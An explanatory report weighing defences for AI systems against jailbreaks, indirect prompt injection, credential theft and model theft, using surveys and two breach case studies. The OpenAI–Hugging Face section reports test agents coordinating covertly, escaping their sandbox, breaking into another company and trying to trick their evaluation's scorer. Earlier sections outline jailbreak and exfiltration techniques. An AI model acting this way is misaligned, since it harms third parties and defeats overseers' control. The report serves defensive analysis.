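# Choosing among defences for AI systems: adversarial training, watermarking, red teaming and access controls

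## The four defences and what each one protects

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from people who want to misuse, deceive or steal them. Much of it is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, permissions and guarded servers. Some of it is new, because a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text in reply) can fail in ways that a database cannot. An attacker sometimes needs only a well-chosen sentence. Organisations that build or use these models have many defences to choose from, and few can pay for all of them. Four of the best known are adversarial training, access control, red teaming and watermarking, which do quite different jobs.

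### A company assistant and what can go wrong with it

A company might give its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches shared files and sends messages on an employee's behalf. This assistant is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. At least five things can go wrong with it.

An employee might jailbreak the model, which means giving it an input that gets it to produce what its developer has forbidden. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists some common methods: asking the model to play a character who has no rules, instructing it never to refuse, or putting the request in a code or a rare language that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. The attacker here is the user, and the harm often falls on people outside the company, for example if the employee wanted help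 writing malware.

An outsider might use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads and wrongly obeys. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which the attacker overrides the wishes of the model's designer rather than its user. Prompt injection works because the model receives the text of an email through the same channel as the employee's request to summarise it, and cannot reliably tell material from commands. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

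Criminals already send such emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. Each email had a password-protected attachment to catch the human reader and hidden text that could make an AI assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another case, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. The attackers use simple hiding places, such as invisible text and HTML comments. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

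Attackers can also use injection to steal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that make this possible: the system can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. The company assistant meets all three. In the usual version of the attack, the hidden instructions make the assistant look up something confidential and write it into the address of a link, and the attacker's server receives the data when somebody clicks the link. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's commercial assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not require a click. Microsoft fixed it in 2025, but on 3 December 2026 the research group Cato AI Labs disclosed three more ways to make Copilot leak company data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*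 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the victim did not have to open the attacker's email. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

The remaining threats do not involve deceiving the model. A thief might steal an employee's password, or the token (a long string that a program presents in place of a password) that the assistant uses to log in to the mail system. The thief can then read the mail directly.

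Somebody might also steal the model. The direct way is to copy its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. The indirect way is model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to learn about the model or to build a copy that performs about as well. NIST points out that extraction is often a step towards stronger attacks, which an attacker can prepare once they know the model's internals. Theft is mostly the vendor's problem if the company rents its assistant, but it is the company's problem if it has trained a model on its own files. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the literature and reports that practitioners worry most about model theft and poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), while most research on attacks deals with deceptive inputs.

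Finally, people can pass off generated content as human work. An employee might have the assistant write fifty glowing customer reviews and post them under invented names. This harms readers without any breach of the system.

### What each defence does

Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. For the assistant, that could mean giving the model many practice emails that contain hidden instructions and training it to prefer answers that ignore those instructions. A company that rents its model depends largely on the vendor to do this training.

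Access control is the set of rules that decide which person, program or AI agent may use which data and actions. A common principle is least privilege: give each of them only the access its task needs. The assistant might search one employee's files but not the whole company's, and draft a payment but not send it. (Zero trust, a design that checks every request and trusts none for where it comes from, takes the same idea further.)

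Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or paying others to attack it, to find its weaknesses. The testers might send the assistant invoices designed to trick it for a week and then report which ones worked.

A content watermark is a hidden signal in generated text, images or audio that shows they came from a particular AI system. Someone with the right detector can look for the signal wherever the content ends up. An ownership watermark, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour that a developer builds into a model to recognise a stolen copy.

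| Threat | Adversarial training | Access control | Red teaming | Content watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Lowers the chance of success | Limits who can try and which tools the model can use | Finds inputs that work | Does not stop it; may mark the output |
| Indirect prompt injection | Lowers the chance of success | Limits what a deceived assistant can read, change or send | Finds inputs that work | No effect |
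| Stolen credentials | No effect | Limits what the thief can reach | Finds weak accounts, if the testers look there | No effect |
| Stolen model | No effect on copying the weights | Guards the weights and limits queries | Finds gaps in storage and query limits | No effect |
| Content passed off as human | No effect | Almost no effect | Can test whether the mark survives editing | Helps people identify the content, if the mark survives |

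Parts of this table follow Google's *Controls*, a list that matches security measures to the risks they address. It gives adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive data and other risks. It gives limits on an agent's permissions as a defence against "rogue actions", and restrictions on internal access to models as a defence against model theft. Red teaming applies to every risk on the list, which makes sense for a method of finding problems. The list does not include watermarking.

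NIST says that no watermarking technique is effective and robust in all circumstances, and that researchers have built attacks that defeat watermarks with high success rates. A watermark can also only identify output from systems that apply it. If the fake reviews came from another company's model, a detector for this assistant's watermark would miss them.

Many organisations also use filters, which are separate models or rules that check what enters or leaves the main model and can block it. Like adversarial training, filters mostly lower the chance that an attack gets through.

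### Expected loss, residual risk and cost

A little arithmetic makes the differences clearer. The expected loss from a threat is the number of attacks in a period, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage of a success:

expected loss = attacks × chance of success × damage

As an invented example, suppose the assistant receives 200 emails with hidden instructions in a year, one in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the company $20,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $200,000 a year. If adversarial training cuts the success rate to one in a hundred, the expected loss falls to $40,000. If access controls instead limit the damage to $2,000 per success without changing the original success rate, it falls to $20,000.

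Red teaming on its own leaves the loss at $200,000. It may show that the true rate was one in five, or that most of the damage comes through a single permission that nobody uses, but the loss falls only when somebody acts on the findings. A content watermark does not change the figure either, because it addresses losses among people who read the output after it has left the system.

These roles overlap somewhat. Access control can also reduce the number of attacks by keeping strangers away from the assistant, and requiring a person to approve every payment can stop an attack outright. The average loss also doesn't show how severe a single loss could be. Ten successful attacks at $20,000 each and one leak of the whole customer database might have the same expected loss, but a small company may survive only the ten smaller losses.

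Some risk remains whatever the company buys. NIST's security glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. In the example with access rules, the residual risk is $20,000 a year, which the company can accept, insure against or pay to reduce further.

Against the reduction in loss stands the price of the defence. Appel describes the choice of countermeasures as always partly an economic decision, with trade-offs between security and cost and between accuracy and robustness. Five kinds of cost matter here, and only some of them show up on an invoice:

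- Computing. Adversarial training takes extra training runs. Other defences cost something on every request: NIST describes one that runs several altered copies of each prompt through the model and combines the answers.
- Staff time. People have to run the attacks, keep the permissions up to date and read the logs.
- Wrongly refused requests. An employee asks for a summary of a memo about phishing, and the assistant declines because the memo quotes a phishing email.
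- Lost usefulness. An assistant that may not write to outsiders can't leak files to them by email, but it can't answer customers either.
- Delay. A payment waits for a manager's approval, or a launch waits for the red team to finish.

A defence can trivially make a model safe by having it refuse every request, but this also makes the model useless, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The success rate of attacks therefore means little without a measure of how well the system still does its ordinary work. NIST likewise recommends measuring qualities such as safety and accuracy together. Often one defence is safer and another more accurate, and the organisation has to decide which matters more.

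### Why published scores are a poor guide

Developers publish figures for the chance of success, one of the three numbers in the formula, but these often come from tests with a different kind of attacker from the one a defender expects to face. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

A typical test runs a fixed set of known attacks against the defended model. Other people wrote those attacks earlier, against other systems, so none of them targets this defence. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. If the assistant ignores an email that says "forward this file", the attacker can reword the instruction as a security check that the employee's request supposedly depends on, then try again and keep whatever works.

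Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Scoring can also overstate how well a defence works. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge internally and reject every output the judge classifies as harmful. The defence would then always get a perfect score, even if it let through harmful outputs that the judge misses.

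A defence that experts can break may still be worth paying for if you are the company with the assistant. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. A criminal who sends the same phishing email to thousands of firms may not go to that trouble for any one of them. NIST similarly argues that testing before release, even though it offers no guarantee, can close off many routes and make an attack too difficult for would-be attackers. But the near-zero score doesn't show how much a defence is worth, because an attack's chance of success depends on who is attacking and how long they keep at it.

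Access controls depend less on the attacker's wording. If the mail system blocks the assistant from writing to outside addresses, rephrasing the hidden instruction won't change that. NIST suggests designing systems this way, on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious input can and will produce malicious output. An adaptive attacker will look for a gap in the rules instead. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) shows how the Copilot attack combined several bypasses to get past both Microsoft's detector for injected prompts and its safeguard on links. A rule about outgoing email would not have closed the route through links.

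## What organisations say they have adopted: the 2026 surveys

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, which Lenny Zeltser ran with fellow security specialist Sounil Yu. Organisations that protected their AI systems most often used general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features that AI and cloud providers build into their services came next, followed by controls that organisations built themselves and, last, products made specially for AI security. The article ranks the four without giving percentages, so it is unclear how far ahead the general-purpose tools were.

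The survey also asked which AI assets had a dedicated control, meaning one set up for that asset in particular. Three parts of an AI agent were the least likely to have one. In the company assistant from the last section, they would be:

- the orchestration layer, which is the software that connects the model to the mail system and the shared files;
- runtime data, which is the prompts, retrieved files and memory that the model works from;
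- the agent's identity, which is the set of credentials it uses to log in.

Hidden instructions in an email reach the model as runtime data, and a thief who steals the assistant's token has stolen its identity.

An asset without a dedicated control may still have some protection, since the company's ordinary login system might manage an AI assistant's credentials along with everyone else's. But respondents don't seem comfortable with this, as they most often named runtime data and agents' identities as their main worry. AI-generated code was the AI asset respondents most often had, and fewer than half of the organisations with it had a dedicated control for it, yet almost nobody named it as a main worry. They may trust their existing code scanners to check it, or, as Zeltser points out, they may not have thought about it much.

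A shortage of products doesn't explain the missing controls. Zeltser also keeps a catalogue of 239 AI security products, sorted with the AI Defense Matrix, a grid of AI assets and security tasks. Runtime data, with 244 entries, and orchestration tools, with 212, are among the best-covered assets (one product can have several entries). Buyers may not have got round to these products, or may doubt that they work. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) lists the topics of the survey's ten questions, which don't include the reasons for a choice.

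The survey was voluntary, anonymous and open to anyone whose job includes securing AI. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser also asked readers to pass the survey to a peer responsible for AI security. Respondents probably think about the subject more than most people, so adoption in general may be lower than in the survey. Several respondents may also work for the same organisation.

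### More policies than technical controls

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives percentages from a survey of 113 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of their organisations' security. IANS, which sells research and advice to security executives, conducted the survey with the recruitment company Artico Search. In the table, a non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to a program instead of a person.

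| Measure | Share of the 113 security chiefs |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| Formal register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Logging and monitoring of prompts | 31% |
| Inventory of non-human identities | 21% |
| Detection of, and defences against, prompt injection | 19% |
| AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | 16% |
| Filtering of outputs | 15% |
| Non-human identities included in access reviews | 14% |

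About 71% had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it was not currently a priority. The article has no figures for adversarial training or watermarking, which are mostly jobs for the companies that build models.

With 113 respondents, each percentage point is about one person. Even in a random sample of this size, 16% would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of the last few rows means little. The gap between the 66% with a policy and the 16% with red teaming is much too large to be chance.

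Some of the low figures may leave out defences that a vendor runs. Microsoft built a detector for injected prompts into Copilot, but a security chief whose company subscribes to Copilot might not count it as something the company has implemented. Relying on a vendor is a weaker reason for skipping tests, because a vendor can test its model but doesn't know which files, accounts and outside services each customer will connect. In the IANS survey, 74% of AI environments pulled in data from external sources.

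Organisations also report AI policies more readily than they put them into practice. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) compares the answers of 57 security leaders and 536 practitioners to the same question. Half of the leaders said that their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. With only 57 leaders, chance alone could produce a gap almost that large. But 44% of the leaders also said that their organisation was still in the early stages of writing its AI policies, and Bromiley notes that some leaders claimed both. One respondent described the job as drafting governance and giving advice that leadership ignores.

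### Why practitioners adopt or neglect defences

One long-standing explanation is that the people who build AI systems don't know how to defend them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies that support this. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people in 2023 and found that a key obstacle was a lack of exposure to attacks and the related tools. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found that awareness of threats was low because teams put working features ahead of security. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, since few companies at the time had agents that could send email or change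 files.

Kakkad and colleagues also ran a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This fits the older studies, but it is weak evidence because the researchers made six such comparisons among 12 people, and neither of the two results for security would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

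Even specialists may have little experience. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in China, reports that more than half of its 17 participants had less than a year's experience. Since all of them did this work or were close to it, the study can't explain why other organisations do no red teaming. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which used a larger questionnaire, similarly sought people with experience in AI systems and activities such as robustness testing or auditing, so it was not designed to measure how many ordinary companies do either.

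More recent surveys suggest that inconvenience matters as well as ignorance. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most of whom considered it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every possible attack. But only a quarter put an explicit definition of what an agent may do among their two main controls, which made it the least popular choice. (Some of the others may define permissions too, without ranking this in their top two.)

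Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells software for restricting connections between systems, told Zorz that it is hard to know in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Teams therefore plan to tighten the rules later and rarely do. Illumio would benefit if companies believed this, but the survey gives it some support, since 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

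Adrian Sanabria, an adviser at IANS, says companies need to do a lot of custom work before red teaming their internal AI systems becomes useful. He recommends automating the tests so they run on every deployment. A company with one AI assistant and a small security team might reasonably hesitate to take this on.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Of these, 87% said that AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive, but 45% ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, against 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. Stated priorities are weak evidence of what companies do, and Pogorelec notes that managers' answers about their own teams show what they believe is running. In Zorz's survey,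 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Money is a constraint too, though the budget surveys are hard to interpret. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) describes AI as the leading driver of new security spending. The market research company ETR surveyed 517 technology leaders and found AI security overtaking cloud security as the top priority.

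"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems, using AI to protect other systems, or defending against attackers who use AI. Many surveys do not separate these three meanings, though the consulting firm BCG does. Bromiley reports that 63% of security leaders had shifted their priorities over the past year towards using AI for defence, and 16% towards protecting against AI-enabled threats. Protecting the organisation's own AI systems was not one of the choices. A company could therefore spend more on AI security without making its own AI assistant any more secure.

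### Whether the controls worked

Surveys can show what people say they have adopted and why. They are much worse at showing whether a control stopped an attack, partly because respondents may never learn of attacks that failed or went unnoticed.

In BCG's survey of 302 security chiefs, those with seven or more AI security controls reported a meaningful effect on threats. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar result from the IANS survey, in which respondents with more mature AI security programmes rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10, against 7.8 for those with immature ones. Both results are respondents' own judgements rather than counts of attacks, and executives who have paid for controls have a motive to believe that the controls help.

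IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches starts from actual incidents, which is an improvement, but its figures are easy to misread. On its page about the 2026 report, IBM says that roughly one in five organisations had an AI-related breach, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. This doesn't mean that one in five companies in general had such a breach. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, gives the sample as 602 companies, and the report covers only companies that had suffered a data breach of some kind. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* gives the more exact figures:

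- 21% of the breached organisations, or about 126 companies, had a security incident involving an AI model or application.
- 92% of those, or about 116 companies, lacked proper AI access controls.
- 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data at all.

IBM (2025) put the first two shares at 13% and 97%. The fall from 97% to 92% is weak evidence of progress, because five percentage points of the 2026 group is only about six companies.

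The 92% figure would not be evidence that access controls help if 92% of other companies lacked them too. The 40% figure allows a rough comparison, because it implies that about 60% of the whole sample reported no such controls. That suggests a real difference, but the two questions don't match. One is about "proper" controls and the other is about having any, and a company that has just suffered an AI breach is likely to decide that its controls were not proper. The sample also includes only companies that had breaches, so it can't show how often access controls prevented one.

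Emerging Europe also reports that breaches cost companies $225,622 less on average if they used identity and access management, the systems that decide who can log in and what they can reach. This was the second-largest saving among the 20 factors that IBM published. It is again only an association, since companies that manage logins well may be better run in other ways. IBM puts the average loss from a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. That figure may be too high for the damage term in the expected-loss formula, because it covers only incidents that companies detected, in a sample of companies with breaches, and a typical successful injection could cost far less.

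### Neglect or a preference for the basics

Security vendors tend to interpret low adoption as neglect. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a SandboxAQ survey of more than 100 security leaders. Of their organisations, 79% used AI in production, but only 6% had a comprehensive "AI-native" security strategy. The article treats continued reliance on traditional tools as part of the problem. Netskope (2026), which surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity professionals, likewise argues that most companies' security was built for a world in which only humans acted. SandboxAQ and Netskope both sell security products, so they gain if customers think their existing tools are inadequate. Under SandboxAQ's measure, a company that carefully restricted its assistant with ordinary permissions could still count among the 94% without a comprehensive AI-native strategy.

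There is a good case for starting with those permissions, because they depend much less on how an attacker words an email than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Zeltser was surprised by the result, but he also thinks it makes sense to use existing tools first and then look for gaps. A company might have read the same research and sensibly decided not to buy a prompt-injection detector yet.

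In Bromiley's report, practitioners named the three defences they considered most effective against attackers who use AI, for example to write phishing emails. They picked behavioural detection (48%) and zero trust (37%) more often than AI-specific controls (23%). Because the question was about attackers, the answers are little help in deciding how to protect an assistant.

Many organisations have not applied basic controls to their AI systems, which suggests that they did not choose those controls deliberately. Only 14% of the security chiefs in the IANS survey included non-human identities in access reviews, and only 13% had defined processes for creating and retiring them. Some of this neglect is older than AI agents, because ordinary scripts and services also use such accounts. CIO Influence reports survey results in which 62% of organisations were trying to build AI security on zero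 trust, 65% admitted that their zero trust controls could not secure non-human identities, and 40% said that their agents had write access to email.

The low adoption of specialised products in these surveys is often defensible, especially for a company that rents its model and gets some filtering from the vendor. The low figures for access reviews are harder to defend, because a cautious company would have chosen these basic controls instead.

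## Two breaches that turned on access: Salesloft Drift in 2025 and Hugging Face in 2026

Incident reports can show how a neglected account leads to a loss, which the surveys cannot. In August 2025 thieves used access tokens belonging to an AI chat product to copy data from other companies' sales systems. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Comparing both breaches with the zero trust approach shows which checks were missing.

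### How zero trust works

Many company networks work like an office building with one guard at the front door. Anyone who gets past can walk into most rooms. Zero trust puts a check at every room. NIST set out the standard version in 2020, in Special Publication 800-207.

In this check, a policy decision point judges each request and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. ColorTokens' *Zero Trust Architecture*, a security vendor's guide, explains that the enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. It can include software on the requester's computer as well as a gateway in front of the resource. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems, lists what the decision can take into account: the requester's identity and role, the health of their device, their location, how sensitive the resource is, and whether the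 request fits their usual behaviour. The system keeps assessing the risk after letting someone in.

Suppose a company's email assistant requests a supplier's bank details. A simple system checks the assistant's token and, if it is valid, hands over the record. Under zero trust, the decision point could still refuse the request because it came from an unfamiliar server and was for a kind of record the assistant has never needed.

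Several other practices support these checks. Credentials should expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Tetrate, which sells networking software, says that each decision to grant access should cover only one session or even one request. Network segmentation divides a network into parts with checks between them, so that a thief in one part can't easily reach the rest. Logs record who asked for what. NETSCOUT, which sells network monitoring, says that access decisions become more accurate as an organisation collects more of this data. Programs and agents, like people, also need their own identities. If ten agents share one account, the company can't easily tell which of them did something, or shut one out without shutting out the other nine.

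### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells software to sales teams, and its product Drift is an AI chat agent. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another without a password. Under OAuth, a program typically holds an access token, which works for a limited time, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens.

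The Hacker News (2025) reports that the thieves took both kinds of token from Salesloft. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the campaign, says they used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. In that time they exported large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, user details and sales opportunities among the stolen records.

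The thieves then searched these records for more credentials, such as keys to accounts with Amazon's cloud service and the data company Snowflake. ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* quotes Google's assessment that finding credentials was their main purpose. People sometimes paste passwords and keys into support cases when they ask for help, which makes those cases worth searching.

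Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Some may have had a token exposed without losing data, though CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number of compromised customers in the hundreds.

Field Effect, a security company, reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day. The cutoff came twelve days after the thieves first used the tokens. The breach was wider than it first appeared. Wiz, another security company, reports that on 9 August the thieves read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through a separate product, Drift Email. Google did not confirm this until 28 August. It revoked the affected tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace.

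None of these accounts describes an attack on a model. The thieves got the records with the tokens, which would have worked equally well if Drift had been a calendar app. They did not need to jailbreak Drift or feed it hidden instructions, so defences for the model itself would have made no difference.

Better access control could have helped at every stage:

| What happened | Control that could have helped | Likely effect |
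|---|---|---|
| Thieves took tokens from Salesloft | Stricter access to stored tokens, and segmentation inside Salesloft | Might have prevented the breach, but customers could not do this themselves |
| The tokens opened customers' accounts | A check on where each request came from | Would have blocked requests from unfamiliar machines |
| Thieves exported large volumes of records | Least privilege for Drift's account | Would have limited the theft to records that Drift needed |
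| The exports continued for ten days | Logging, with alerts for unusually large exports | Could have shortened the breach |
| Thieves searched the records for keys | Short-lived keys, kept out of support cases | Would have left them with fewer keys that still worked |
| Customers had to replace exposed credentials | An inventory of programs' accounts | Would have made the clean-up faster |

Short-lived access tokens alone would have done little to stop the thieves, who also had refresh tokens and could use them to get new access tokens. Salesloft or its customers would have had to limit the refresh tokens too, for example by accepting them only from Salesloft's own servers. Least privilege would not have fully protected the data either. A sales chatbot has good reasons to read customer records, so even a carefully restricted Drift account would have given the thieves some of them.

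Google advised customers to review every outside service connected to Drift and replace each service's credentials. This is slow for a company without an inventory of the accounts its programs use, and most organisations in the IANS survey did not have such an inventory.

### The boundary around OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block such work. Containment then depended largely on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where each agent worked.

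OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on the incident that the agents had no direct internet access. They could reach one internal service, which stored copies of software packages so that agents could install what they needed. This design seemed reasonable because an agent that can't install packages is of little use for writing software.

The agents got out through the package service. In its later technical report, OpenAI explains that many research workloads used the same credential to log in to the service. In May, agents in training runs began using this shared access to leave notes for one another, without exploiting a security flaw. In June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get administrator rights over the service. The service failed on 4 July under heavy use by the agents, and OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked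 the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another unknown flaw in the service and reached the public internet.

The sandboxes were therefore only partly separate from one another, since they all connected to the same service. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining how the agents used this connection (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers so that they could trick it.

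The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked. Most of the evidence about which controls failed therefore comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, both of which have reputations to protect.

### How far the credentials reached inside Hugging Face

On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The agents used credentials like these, together with flaws in the software that processed datasets, to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they affected 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

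Once they were inside, they found credentials that opened far more than they should have. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's own report, picks out three ordinary mistakes:

- A shared account had administrator rights over several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together) because of an old configuration error.
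- A compromised program could read the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let the agents make valid tokens of their own.
- A key to the company's private network was in a place where programs ran outside data.

The noze article argues that these mistakes contributed more to the incident's severity than the unknown software flaws did. That seems right for the later stages, though the agents needed the flaws to get in. Least privilege would have limited the shared account, and better segmentation would have kept the signing key and the network key away from programs that handled untrusted files. If the 14 users' tokens had expired soon after they were exposed, they might have been useless by the time the agents found them.

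Hugging Face had logs, and several of its monitoring systems raised alerts. According to noze, the company did not connect these alerts while the attack was in progress. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a more flattering account, in which AI-assisted analysis of combined signals revealed the intrusion. Both accounts could be true if the analysis worked but came late. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July.

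The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. According to the noze summary, they reached five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests and read an internal database without changing it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

As with Drift, nobody attacked a model. This time the models were the attackers.

### Missed warnings and changes since

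IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on monitoring and response than on access. OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports this reading. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at that point.

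OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI has since removed the package service from the research environment where the agents ran. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and puts them behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one layer should not be enough to let a workload out. It is also expanding a system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff.

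OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it made the comparison, and an alert in June had not led anyone to stop the test. A new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

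Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The attack had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The complaint also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

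The state accuses OpenAI of deception about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

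No court has yet tested these allegations. But the warnings in OpenAI's own report make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an escape. The agents had tried to get out through the package service before, although the flaw they used in July was new.

### Should access control come first?

Stolen or leaked credentials were central to both breaches, and better-managed accounts would have reduced the damage. Both breaches therefore seem to support putting access control ahead of other defences. But two incidents are too few to show how often attackers succeed by other means, and these two are well known partly because they were so large.

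Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed similar cases, in which three of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Some of the techniques were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Delinea sells access-control products, though, and Anthropic's cases came from the same unusual setting as OpenAI's, in which a developer asks a model to attack something.

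Breaches through credentials are also easier to detect and explain than attacks on models. Using a stolen token can leave a log entry with the account name and time, which investigators can match with records elsewhere. This is how OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same incident. When an email assistant follows a hidden instruction, the log may show only that it opened files it had permission to open, so a theft through the Copilot flaws might have looked like ordinary work. Incident reports may therefore make credentials seem more important than they are.

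It is easy to overstate the difference. The Drift thieves used valid tokens for ten days, and it is still hard to say who they were. Field Effect reports that Google linked the campaign to a group probably based in China, while an extortion group called ShinyHunters separately claimed responsibility.

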